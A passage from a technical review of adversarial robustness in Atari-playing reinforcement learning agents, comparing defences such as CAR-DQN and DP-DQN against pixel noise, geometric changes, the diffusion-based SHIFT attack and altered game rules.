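| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 31.2 | 29.0 |
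| | WocaR-DQN | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.1 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| | CAR-DQN | 33.2 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,232 | 1,215 | 1,209 | 1,051 | 1,030 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,329 | 1,346 | 733 | 1,093 |
| | WocaR-DQN | 1,315 | 1,312 | 1,312 | 1,302 | 1,323 | 1,041 | 1,094 |
| | CAR-DQN | 1,350 | 1,347 | 1,348 | 1,338 | 1,332 | 1,234 | 1,191 |
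| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 46,372 | 45,226 | 44,960 | 25,548 | 20,910 | 12,324 | 3,074 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 46,082 | 45,990 | 42,036 | 42,162 | 25,434 | 23,248 |
| | WocaR-DQN | 43,686 | 45,636 | 45,636 | 21,068 | 19,386 | 15,050 | 6,538 |
| | CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 47,526 | 49,456 | 32,878 | 28,588 | 21,102 | 15,592 |

At a perturbation size of 1/255, CAR-DQN's scores barely drop under either attack. Its clean scores also compare well with those of the standard DQN it started from, which scored 33.9 in Freeway, 1,317 in BankHeist and 41,492 in RoadRunner. This does not quite show that robustness left the clean scores unharmed, because CAR-DQN had 4.5 million more training steps. A standard DQN trained for those extra steps might also have improved, so the comparison needs one as a control.

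Freeway is the only game where CAR-DQN's clean score is lower than the standard DQN's, and the bounds may be the cause. A version of CAR-DQN trained with a PGD search scored 34.0 in Freeway on clean frames and 33.7 under PGD at 1/255. It was weaker under larger perturbations, losing every point in Pong at 5/255, and its action certification rate was 0 in all four games.

Li and colleagues' training curves cover five random seeds per method. In these curves, CAR-DQN's clean and attacked scores rise together, while SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN decline in BankHeist and RADIAL's clean score declines in RoadRunner. The table, however, covers only one trained agent per method, and training runs can differ a lot. For example, the CAR-DQN agent in the main RoadRunner table had a certification rate of 0.760, while the one in the norm comparison had 0.947.

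### RoadRunner at larger budgets

In RoadRunner, however, RADIAL scores higher than CAR-DQN at 3/255 and 5/255 under both attacks. Li and colleagues attribute this to RADIAL's loose bounds and its margin between actions, which they say increase resistance to larger perturbations but lower the clean score. To test this explanation, they retrained both agents in RoadRunner with larger budgets.

| Training budget | Agent | Clean | PGD 1/255 | PGD 3/255 | PGD 5/255 |
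|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
| | CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |
| 3/255 | RADIAL-DQN | 34,656 | 35,094 | 35,082 | 32,770 |
| | CAR-DQN | 47,348 | 46,284 | 43,578 | 27,060 |
| 5/255 | RADIAL-DQN | 35,160 | 36,158 | 36,732 | 34,826 |
| | CAR-DQN | 42,545 | 43,230 | 37,845 | 39,235 |

CAR-DQN scores higher than RADIAL whenever the test budget equals the training budget. RADIAL scores higher when both are trained at 3/255 and tested at 5/255, so it is more robust to attacks larger than those used in training.

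This table is also the paper's best evidence that robustness lowers scores in practice. Raising the training budget from one grey level to five lowered CAR-DQN's clean score by 14% and RADIAL's by 24%. CAR-DQN's drop is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, although it comes from one agent per budget.

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to four simulated robots, with budgets from 0.05 to 0.15. The robust version with a PGD search matched or beat the undefended agent's clean score on three and scored 7% lower on the fourth, Ant.

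### How small the budget has to be

Li and colleagues estimate the share of exceptional states at around $\varepsilon^d$ for $d$ pixels, which is vanishingly small. This estimate is valid if ties between actions occur at isolated points. But if Q-values change continuously, any path from frames where "up" is best to frames where "down" is best must pass through a tie. The ties then form a boundary, and the region near it shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The argument still works because the two actions are worth nearly the same at the boundary, so choosing the wrong one there loses little value.

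Volume is a poor guide because a game produces only a tiny fraction of all possible frames. A more useful test is whether two frames that occur in play and call for different actions can be altered to look identical. Each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$, so this is possible only if the two frames differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ at every pixel, which is two grey levels at the standard budget of 1/255 and ten at 5/255.

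Suppose the ball in Pong is 100 grey levels brighter than the background. Two frames with the ball in clearly different places then differ by 100 levels at some pixels, and an attacker would need a budget of 50/255 to make them indistinguishable. By this estimate, the assumption holds well beyond the budgets in the four-game test, at least for objects that stand out. Faint objects would become ambiguous at smaller budgets, and the limit does not apply to attacks that redraw the scene with a diffusion model.

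Changing a truck's pixels by five grey levels does not hide it, so the clean-score losses in RoadRunner at 5/255 are more likely to come from the training methods than from a true conflict between robustness and score.

These agents receive only a single frame, which is a weakness at any budget because two Pong situations that require different actions can look the same. $Q^*$ is defined on the full state of the game, so an agent that can't observe the full state can't follow it exactly.

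### Choosing the action with the best worst case

If an altered frame really could come from several situations, an agent can choose an action that is acceptable in all of them. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, built agents around this rule:

$$\pi(\tilde s)=\arg\max_a\ \min_{m\in M}Q(m,a)$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the frame the agent sees, and $M$ is its belief, a set of states that might be the true one. Suppose "up" is worth 10 in one possible state and −10 in another, while "stay" is worth 3 and 2. The agent stays, because the worst outcome is 2 for "stay" and −10 for "up". It uses the same rule in its Bellman target during training.

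The rule is too cautious if $M$ contains every state within the budget, so the agent narrows $M$ down. In small problems, it drops any state it could not have reached from the states it might have been in earlier. For Atari games, Sun and Zheng use the fact that pixel noise nearly always produces a frame the game could never show. They train a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy images into clean ones, on unaltered game frames. At each decision, the model produces several cleaned-up versions of the current frame, and these form the belief.

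Sun and Zheng trained the Atari agent, DP-DQN, with a budget of 1/255 and tested it on Pong and Freeway at up to 15/255, three times the largest budget in Li and colleagues' tests. One version of DP-DQN uses a standard diffusion model and another uses a faster one. Each score at 15/255 is the average of ten episodes.

| Game | Agent | Clean | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | −20.0 |
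| | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| | DP-DQN, standard | 19.9 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| | DP-DQN, fast | 20.8 | 18.3 | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| | DP-DQN, standard | 28.8 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
| | DP-DQN, fast | 31.2 | 30.7 | 29.4 | 28.9 |

Sun and Zheng found that WocaR-DQN, which scored 21.6 in Freeway, moves forward whatever it sees, so its score doesn't reflect resistance to noise. The 2-norm agent in Li and colleagues' comparison, which scored about 22 with and without an attack, may also have been moving forward regardless of what it saw.

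DP-DQN's scores suggest that 15 grey levels of noise leave nearly all the useful information in the frame, so a good enough agent can be robust in Pong and Freeway without losing much score. The standard version's clean score is about one point below perfect in Pong and five below a standard DQN in Freeway. Sun and Zheng suspect that no fixed policy is best against every type of attack, but their faster version loses only 0.2 points in Pong and about three in Freeway, so part of the loss comes from the choice of diffusion model.

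The Freeway figures for SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN at 1/255 and 3/255 are identical to those of Liang and colleagues, which are hard to reconcile with other tests. DP-DQN's lead at small budgets is therefore uncertain. S-DQN, which also cleans up its input, looked robust until it was tested with an attack that accounted for the noise S-DQN adds. Sun and Zheng leave open the problem of designing an attacker that exploits or manipulates DP-DQN's belief.

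### Which part of the method protects the agent

Sun and Zheng tested the parts of DP-DQN separately in Pong, under PA-AD at 15/255. The worst-case rule alone, applied to random frames within the budget, lost every point. The diffusion model with an ordinary DQN scored 18.8, and the full method scored 19.3. With ten episodes each, that half-point difference could be chance, so the diffusion model seems to account for almost all of the full method's performance.

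*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) examined the worst-case rule. The original method uses this rule both in the training target and at test time, where it slows every decision. If its use in the training target provided the protection, one could drop the rule after training.

They therefore trained a second kind of agent, PB-GT, which gathers experience under attack with the worst-case rule but learns from the ordinary target. They tested both sets of Q-values with both ways of choosing actions. The main test was a 5 by 5 grid where each step subtracts a point, gold adds 10 and a bomb subtracts 10. Episodes stop after 1,000 steps, and the attacker can misreport the agent's position by one cell. The last column is the average, over 500 seeds, of each seed's worst result across 21 trained attackers and no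 attack.

| Q-values | Rule at test time | Clean | Worst of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | highest value | 7 | −969 |
| Worst-case target | best worst case | −687 | −744 |
| Worst-case target | highest value | −15 | −976 |
| PB-GT | best worst case | −732 | −848 |
| PB-GT | highest value | 7 | −950 |

Most of the protection comes from the rule used at test time. Training Q-values on the worst-case target adds about 100 points if the agent also uses that rule, and otherwise does no better than ordinary training.

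The rule works very badly on clean observations, where about 70% of episodes ran into the step limit. The belief usually still included three or four possible cells, and near the bomb almost every move is dangerous from at least one of them. With the same Q-values, the agent usually reached the gold when it took the highest-valued action. The setting is similar to Zhang and colleagues' three-state game, because a shift of one cell turns one valid position into another.

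The agent lost much less score in a continuous version of the grid, where it averaged 3.7 on clean observations and an ordinary DQN averaged 4.1. When each faced an attacker fitted to it, the agent scored 2.0 and the DQN scored −20.8. In CartPole, the agent kept a perfect score on clean observations across all five seeds.

Venkatesh and colleagues did not test any Atari games. In Pong, by contrast, the worst-case rule alone was useless. The two findings are compatible if the rule needs a small and accurate belief. A grid position has only a few neighbours, whereas random frames within a pixel budget give the agent little information about where the ball is.

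### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Another way to limit the loss of score is to weaken the attacks used in training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. If the agent has to cross the bridge, blinding it halfway makes the task impossible, and training on such attacks teaches it nothing. But if there is a slightly longer route, strong attacks near the bridge can teach the agent to avoid it.

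They therefore let the strength of the attack vary from state to state. Write $Q^*$ for the best achievable value without an attack, $Q^{\text{worst}}$ for the best achievable under the strongest attack, and $Q^{\xi}$ for the best achievable under a chosen attack $\xi$. The attack preserves a fraction $\alpha$ of the reward if

$$Q^{\xi}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q^*(s,a)-Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

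If an action is worth 100 normally and 0 under the strongest attack, $\alpha=0.6$ means an agent adapted to the attack can still get at least 60.

Robustness to a reward-preserving attack need not lower the score if the strongest attack would reduce every action to the same minimum value. In that case, the reward-preserving attack scales all the action values down together, so their order stays the same and the ordinary optimal policy remains optimal.

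If the strongest attack lowers the value of some routes more than others, the best policy can change. Suppose a risky route is worth 10 normally and 0 at worst, and a safe one is worth 8 and 5. When the attack reaches its limit, the risky route is worth $10\alpha$ and the safe one $5+3\alpha$. The safe route is better when $\alpha$ is below about 0.71, but an agent that takes it gives up two points of clean score.

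Computing these values exactly requires the best policy against each attack, so Schott and colleagues trained a network to estimate how much reward an agent keeps at each attack strength. They tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with three seeds. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength resisted attacks of that strength but not attacks that were much weaker or stronger. Training with $\alpha=0.6$ gave higher scores than training with random attack strengths, both on clean observations and at every strength tested. The experiments included no Atari games and no value-based agents like DQN.

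## Perturbations that change what the frame shows, 2023–2025

Noise that changes each pixel by up to fifteen grey levels does not move the ball in Pong, and DP-DQN, which cleans up each frame before acting, loses little of its score under that much noise. Two papers argue that tests that limit the change to each pixel therefore measure the wrong thing. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) points out that the limit excludes changes a person would barely notice, such as a slight rotation of the picture. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that it also excludes changes that move or remove an object.

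A simple example supports the first objection. If the ball is 100 grey levels brighter than the background and the whole picture moves one pixel to the right, the pixels at the ball's edges change by 100 grey levels, so this small shift needs a budget of 100/255. Noise of 15/255 on every pixel is easier to see but needs less than a sixth of that budget.

### Rotating, shifting and brightening the picture

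Korkmaz applied six simple changes to the frames. None of them requires access to the agent's network, because the same change works on every frame. The brightness and contrast change, for example, replaces each pixel value $s$ with $\alpha s+\beta$.

The agents were a standard Double DQN, SA-DQN and RADIAL, with ten runs each. Korkmaz measured the damage as

$$\mathcal I=\frac{\text{clean score}-\text{score with altered frames}}{\text{clean score}-\text{lowest score in the game}},$$

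which is 0 if the agent loses nothing and 1 if it loses everything.

| Game | Change | Standard | SA-DQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | brightness and contrast (α = 1.2, β = 40) | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 |
| | compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| | change of perspective (corners move up to 1 pixel) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | blur (5 by 5 pixels) | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 |
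| | rotation by 1.4° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| | shift by 1 pixel each way | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pong | brightness and contrast (α = 1.7, β = 40) | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | compression artefacts | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | change of perspective (corners move up to 3 pixels) | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| | blur (3 by 3 pixels) | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| | rotation by 3° | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
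| | shift by 2 pixels and 1 pixel | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On an 84 by 84 frame, a rotation of 1.4° moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by about one pixel, yet it cut the standard agent's BankHeist score to 2 points. Korkmaz also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which computes a new perturbation for each frame from the agent's own network. It did about as much damage as the simple changes, leaving the agent with 15 points in BankHeist and −20.8 in Pong.

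Korkmaz also argues that the simple changes are harder to see, citing LPIPS scores. LPIPS compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures, and it roughly matches human judgement of how similar they look. By this measure, all six changes in Pong and five of the six in BankHeist stayed closer to the original frame than the Carlini–Wagner perturbation did.

The comparison depends on which computed attack is used. The Carlini–Wagner perturbation had an LPIPS distance of 0.61 in Pong and 0.066 in BankHeist. In Freeway, Sun and colleagues measured a distance of only 0.0018 for one-grey-level PGD noise, as used in the standard test, while a 1° rotation had a distance of 0.035, about twenty times as large. Some of Korkmaz's settings are also plainly visible. The Pong brightness setting turns a grey level of 100 into 210, and Sun and colleagues note that people can easily spot a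 3° rotation in Pong.

Median blur in Pong shows a limitation of LPIPS. The filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. An object that covers fewer than five of the nine pixels in a 3 by 3 block doesn't affect the median, so the filter could erase something as small as the ball. The LPIPS distance between the original and blurred frames was still only 0.035, because the rest of the picture hardly changes.

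### Are the defended agents weaker?

Korkmaz also makes the stronger claim that adversarially trained agents are less robust than standard ones. The table doesn't show whether this is true, because nearly every value is close to 1 and Korkmaz used the same settings that had already made the standard agents fail. SA-DQN lost less performance than the standard agent in five of the twelve rows and more in four. In BankHeist with blur, SA-DQN lost almost no performance, while the standard agent's performance collapsed.

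The claim rests on a second experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes. Brightening the frame by 3.1 to 20 grey levels made an adversarially trained agent's performance collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on the standard agent. This is surprising because adding up to five grey levels to every pixel is within a budget of 5/255. A collapse in Pong would fit Oikarinen and colleagues' finding that SA-DQN loses nearly every point at that budget. In BankHeist, their SA-DQN agent kept 91% of its score under PGD at 5/255, so a collapse there would mean that PGD had missed a very simple perturbation or that the two SA-DQN agents were quite different.

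Korkmaz explains the weakness in terms of spatial frequency, which is high for fine detail and low for broad patches of light and dark. Computed perturbations mainly add fine detail. Agents trained to resist these perturbations may become more sensitive to changes at other frequencies, such as an overall change in brightness.

Sun and colleagues later ran their own comparison of standard DQN and SA-DQN, with mixed results. In Pong with altered brightness and contrast, SA-DQN scored 11, while the standard agent lost every point. Both agents lost Pong by a wide margin when the picture was blurred, rotated by 1° or shifted by one pixel. In Freeway, SA-DQN did better than standard DQN with blur (27 against 18) and worse with rotation (21 against 26.6). These results don't support a general ranking of the two agents, but they do support Korkmaz's narrower point that resistance to pixel noise is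 weak evidence of resistance to a slightly displaced picture.

### Defences that redraw the frame

DP-DQN uses a diffusion model to remove noise from a frame in small steps. Sun and Zheng add a little noise to the frame before running these steps. Extra steps slow the agent but don't lower its score, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the size of the attack in advance.

This version of DP-DQN cleans each frame separately. Sun and Zheng expected it to need a memory of earlier frames only against a stronger attacker that changed the frame's meaning as well as its pixels.

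DMBP (diffusion model-based predictor; Yang and Xu, 2024) is a defence with such a memory. It estimates the true state from the noisy observation, the agent's last action, and its own estimates of earlier states. It makes 50 estimates in parallel, and the agent acts on their average. Since each estimate depends on earlier ones, a small error could grow from step to step, so Yang and Xu also train the model on its own imperfect estimates so that it learns to recover from them.

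Yang and Xu built DMBP for agents that learn from recorded data and observe a short list of numbers, such as a robot's joint positions. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), DMBP has two practical drawbacks: the user has to set the number of denoising steps by hand for each type and size of noise, and a simple implementation relies on knowing the true state at the start.

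Sun and colleagues adapted DMBP to Atari frames, with a memory of four steps, and it recovered most of the score lost to Korkmaz's changes. In Pong, the agent using DMBP scored 20 with altered brightness and contrast, 20 with blur, 17.8 with a one-pixel shift and 14.6 with a 1° rotation. For the larger Pong rotation and shift in Korkmaz's table, they first trained the diffusion model on randomly rotated or shifted frames, which requires knowing what kind of change to expect. The agent then scored 20 with the rotation and 18.8 with the shift.

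The repair is possible because these changes mostly preserve the information the agent needs. When the whole picture rotates or shifts, the ball and both paddles move together, so their relative positions stay almost the same.

### SHIFT: drawing a plausible but false frame

Sun, Zheng and two colleagues then developed SHIFT (stealthy history-aligned diffusion attack), which a diffusion model could not simply undo. SHIFT itself uses a diffusion model to generate a frame that looks like normal play but shows something false, such as a car that isn't there.

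To define a change of meaning, they write $S^*$ for the set of all frames the game can produce. A perturbed frame $\tilde s$ differs in meaning from the true frame $s$ if the closest frame in $S^*$ is a different one:

$$\arg\min_{s'\in S^*}\|s'-\tilde s\|_2\neq s$$

Faint noise rarely passes this test, because the true frame is still the closest possible frame to the perturbed one. Adding a complete car passes it, because the closest possible frame then shows different traffic.

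Nobody can list every frame in $S^*$, so the attack approximates the idea with three components:

- A diffusion model, trained on clean play, draws a likely next frame from the previous four frames and actions.
- At each denoising step, the attack steers the picture towards frames on which the agent would choose a bad action.
- An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds frames, provides a check on realism. It has seen only clean frames and rebuilds unusual ones badly, so the attack adjusts the picture to reduce the rebuilding error.

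The second component changes how the diffusion model draws each denoising step:

$$\tilde s^{\,i-1}\sim\mathcal N\Big(\mu_i-\sigma_i^2\,\nabla_{\tilde s^{\,i}}\log Q^\pi\big(s,\pi(\tilde s^{\,i})\big),\ \sigma_i^2 I\Big)$$

$\mu_i$ is the average of the diffusion model's possible next pictures, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the random variation. $Q^\pi(s,\pi(\tilde s^{\,i}))$ is the value, in the true state $s$, of the action the agent takes when it sees the false frame. Subtracting the gradient moves the picture in the direction that lowers this value.

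SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, so most of the picture stays correct. In one Freeway example, it adds a car in front of the chicken and the agent slows down. SHIFT-I generates each frame from what the agent has already seen, so the agent sees an imaginary game that stays consistent from frame to frame. In another example, the agent sees a clear road and walks into a real car.

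The attacker needs the true frames, the agent's network and full knowledge of its defence. One diffusion model per game works against all agents. Generating a frame takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.02 for PGD. An Atari agent makes a decision every 0.067 seconds at normal speed, so the attack would have to be three times as fast to keep up, although Sun and colleagues consider it fast enough for real-time use.

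### Scores under SHIFT

Sun and colleagues averaged each score over ten runs and attacked either 100% or 25% of the steps. For the 25% setting, they chose the steps where the agent's highest and lowest Q-values were furthest apart, much as Lin and colleagues did in 2017. The agents received single frames. Without an attack, the standard DQN scored 21.0 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

| Game | Agent | SHIFT-O, 100% | SHIFT-O, 25% | SHIFT-I, 100% | SHIFT-I, 25% |
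|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Standard DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| | SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | −20.8 | −21.0 |
| | WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| | CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −20.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| | DP-DQN | −20.6 | −9.2 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| | DMBP | −14.0 | −9.8 | −20.6 | −20.2 |
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| | SA-DQN | 19.4 | 27.6 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
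| | WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 20.8 |
| | CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 20.8 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
| | DP-DQN | 21.8 | 28.0 | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| | DMBP | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 | 14.6 |

In Pong, SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN lose nearly every point in every column. The two diffusion-based defences do better against SHIFT-O but not against SHIFT-I.

At the 25% setting, SHIFT-O gives the agent the true frame between attacks, while SHIFT-I continues its imaginary game and only stops steering it towards bad actions, so the agent still sees no true frames. This explains why attacking fewer steps helps the agents much less under SHIFT-I. In Freeway, three agents score clearly lower at 25% than at 100%, which suggests steering every frame towards the worst immediate action is not the most harmful strategy over a whole game.

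When SHIFT-I attacked every step, it reduced the scores of all six agents to zero in BankHeist. It did the same in RoadRunner to all except CAR-DQN, which scored 260. However, the standard DQN's clean scores were only about half the usual value in BankHeist (680) and a third in RoadRunner (13,500). These two games are therefore a weaker test of how much good agents would lose.

Sun and colleagues also compared SHIFT with other attacks on DP-DQN in Freeway. The third column below gives the share of steps on which each attack changed the agent's action.

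| Attack on DP-DQN | Score | Actions changed | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.0018 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.1669 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 0.2368 |
| Rotation by 1° | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.0351 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% | 0.0741 |
| SHIFT-O, 100% | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.0008 |
| SHIFT-I, 100% | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.0175 |

Fifteen times as much PGD noise lowers the agent's score by one point, while SHIFT-I lowers it by about twenty. SHIFT-O changes slightly fewer actions than the rotation but lowers the score more, because it selects actions that are bad in the game's true state.

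SHIFT-O's very low LPIPS distance is plausible, because one added car occupies little of the picture. Sun and colleagues also cite the low reconstruction error of SHIFT's frames as evidence of realism, but this evidence is weaker because the same type of autoencoder check guided the attack. A more independent test used a detector for diffusion-generated images, which recognised over 95% of ordinary diffusion-generated frames but less than 5% of SHIFT's.

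### What any agent could do with a false frame

An agent can score low under SHIFT without being unstable. If an attacker can show the same frame in two situations that require different actions, no policy that sees only that frame can choose correctly in both.

This is the conflict in Zhang and colleagues' three-state game. It would arise in Pong if the attacker showed the same picture whether the ball was near the top or the bottom of the screen. A random choice would then be right half the time, while a DQN, which always makes the same choice for the same frame, could be wrong every time. The usual pixel budgets are too small to hide the ball's position this way, but SHIFT has no pixel budget.

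Sun and Zheng describe the general problem as a game in which the attacker sees the true state and the agent sees only the altered one. They prove that an agent choosing the action with the best worst case has a value that falls short of the ordinary optimum by at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=2\varepsilon\gamma\Big(l_r+l_p|S|\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

in the long run. The constants $l_r$ and $l_p$ limit how quickly rewards and transition probabilities change from one state to a nearby one, $|S|$ is the number of states and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The bound is far too large to be useful for Atari, but it shows what a guarantee depends on. The loss stays small only if the altered state is close to the true one and nearby states behave alike. A frame with an imaginary car breaks the first condition.

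The argument applies most strongly to SHIFT-I, whose frames follow an imaginary game. If those frames contained no information about the real game, the fair comparison would be with the best player who can't see the screen. Random play scores −20.7 in Pong, so a score of −21 under such an attack reveals little about an agent's weaknesses. In Freeway, always moving forward scores about 21, so DP-DQN's 10.6 does reveal a weakness. The agent acted on the false frames and would have scored higher by ignoring them.

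SHIFT-O at 25% is a fairer test because three quarters of the frames are accurate. A player who remembers where the ball was could often notice that it had jumped, unless the false frames all came together at the decisive moment. Most of the agents could not notice such a jump, since they see one frame at a time and have no memory. The scores of about −9 to −10 in Pong are therefore probably not the best an agent could achieve.

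SHIFT scores are relevant if an intruder might control the camera feed. They don't contradict a certificate for a budget of 1/255, which covers only small changes to each pixel. They also provide little evidence about how an agent would handle sensor noise, which is very unlikely to produce a convincing image of a car.

### Changing the game itself

Other tests change the game itself and leave the agent's view of it accurate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on 33 Atari games. The source code of these games is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs.

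The difference from observation noise is clear in the equation for the next state. With noise $\nu$, the agent acts on a false frame but the rules $p$ stay the same. In most HackAtari variations, the agent sees the true frame and the rules change to $p'$:

$$s'\sim p\big(\cdot\mid s,\pi(\nu(s))\big)\qquad\text{versus}\qquad s'\sim p'\big(\cdot\mid s,\pi(s)\big)$$

An agent facing noise should act as it would have on the true frame, but if the game itself changes, the best action may change too.

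Blüml and colleagues took agents trained only on the original games and tested them for 30 episodes on each version. The table covers DQN, a newer variant called i-DQN, and PPO, a policy-gradient method. Each cell gives the score in the original game, then in the altered one.

| Variation | DQN | i-DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stays still while the ball moves towards the agent | 19 / −15 | 19 / −18 | 18 / −15 |
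| BankHeist: two police cars chase the player constantly | 1,064 / 0 | 1,291 / 0 | 1,062 / 0 |
| Freeway: all cars are black | 27 / 10 | 33 / 26 | 31 / 25 |

In another version of Freeway, all the cars stand still. This makes crossing trivial for a person, yet the DQN scored about 0. RoadRunner was not among the games tested.

Agents did worse in Pong because they had learned to judge the ball's height from the computer opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball up and down. This stopped working when the opponent stopped moving. The agents received four stacked frames, so they could have worked out the ball's movement directly. IMPALA, a policy-gradient method with a larger network, relied on the opponent less, and its score only dropped from 9 to 6.

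About 130 people also each played one of 15 games. They practiced for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. Their scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, including Pong with the still opponent and Freeway with the stopped cars. In BankHeist their scores fell slightly, so that variation is not clearly easier than the original, although each successful robbery earns more points. The agents still did far worse, losing their entire score.

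Freeway with black cars is a borderline case of observation noise. Only the cars' appearance changes, not their movement, so a filter outside the game could produce the same frames. This would meet the definition, but the change is much larger than a few grey levels and stays the same throughout the game, which makes it more like Korkmaz's brightness changes than PGD. Blüml and colleagues did not test SA-DQN, RADIAL or the other noise defences, so their study does not show whether training against pixel noise makes an agent better or worse at coping with a changed game.

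## What each of the four games is sensitive to

A wrong action loses the agent a single point in Pong and a second or two in Freeway, but in RoadRunner it can end the game. Equally fragile agents can therefore lose very different shares of their score depending on the game.

Unless another source is named, the scores below come from Li and colleagues, who tested seven DQN agents against two attacks, PGD and MinBest, at budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. Four agents (SA-DQN, RADIAL, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN) trained with bounds on the network's output, two were versions of SA-DQN and CAR-DQN that trained with a PGD search instead, and one was a standard DQN. These papers report scores but not what the agents did on screen, so most explanations of the scores are inferences from the games' rules.

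### Pong

The seven agents, two attacks and three budgets give 42 average scores in Pong, and 38 of them are within two points of either 21 or −21.

Pong scores can fall anywhere between -21 and 21. An agent that wins 21 to 16, for example, scores 5. Scores probably end up at the extremes because every rally requires nearly the same thing, getting the paddle to the ball in time, and a DQN makes the same choice whenever it sees the same frame. An agent with a winning shot can therefore use it for all 21 points, unless an attacker can spoil the shot each time.

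An agent can average near zero even when its individual games are lopsided. The PGD-trained CAR-DQN averaged −0.8 under MinBest at 5/255, with a standard error of 2.8. Multiplying that error by the square root of 50, the number of episodes, gives a standard deviation of about 20 points across games. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 21, so the agent must have won nearly every point in some games and lost nearly every point in others. RADIAL averaged 4.9 under the same attack with a standard deviation of only about 4, so most of its games were close.

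Pong scores no longer distinguish the defences at a budget of 1/255. All six defended agents score 21.0 under both attacks, although their action certification rates (the share of frames on which no permitted perturbation can change the action) range from 0 for the two PGD-trained agents to 1.000 for SA-DQN. A new method that scores 21 at this budget only matches SA-DQN's 2020 result.

The agents still score differently at larger budgets. The PGD-trained SA-DQN drops to −19.4 at 3/255, and the version trained with bounds drops to −19.6 at 5/255. WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN score at least 20.6 at 5/255. WocaR-DQN must fail at some larger budget, because Sun and Zheng found that it loses every point at 15/255. Testing more budgets in between would show where each agent starts to lose, which is more informative than reporting another score of 21.

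Certification rates don't predict which agents will still win at these perturbation budgets. At 3/255, every agent's certification rate in Pong is 0, yet five of the six defended agents still win comfortably.

### Freeway

The lowest possible score in Freeway is 0, which an agent gets if its chicken never crosses the road. An agent that always moves up and ignores the traffic sets a second, much higher baseline, because a collision only knocks the chicken back and it can keep trying.

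The best evidence for the second floor is Sun and Zheng's finding that under heavy noise WocaR-DQN moved forward regardless of its input and scored 21.6, about two thirds of the best scores, which are close to 34. The game lasts a little over two minutes, so 34 crossings take about four seconds each and 22 take about six, which means that ignoring the cars apparently adds about two seconds per crossing.

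The agents in this test see one frame at a time, have no memory and make no random choices, so an agent that ignores the frames must take the same action at every step. Freeway has three actions, and always moving down or staying still earns nothing, so such an agent can score only by always moving up.

At least two other agents fit this description. One is a RADIAL agent trained with a loss that Oikarinen and colleagues tried and rejected. It scored 21.75 on clean frames, under PGD at all three budgets, and when forced to take the worst action that the bounds could not rule out. Its certification rate was 1.000.

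The rejected loss, for an action $a$ with learning target $y$, is

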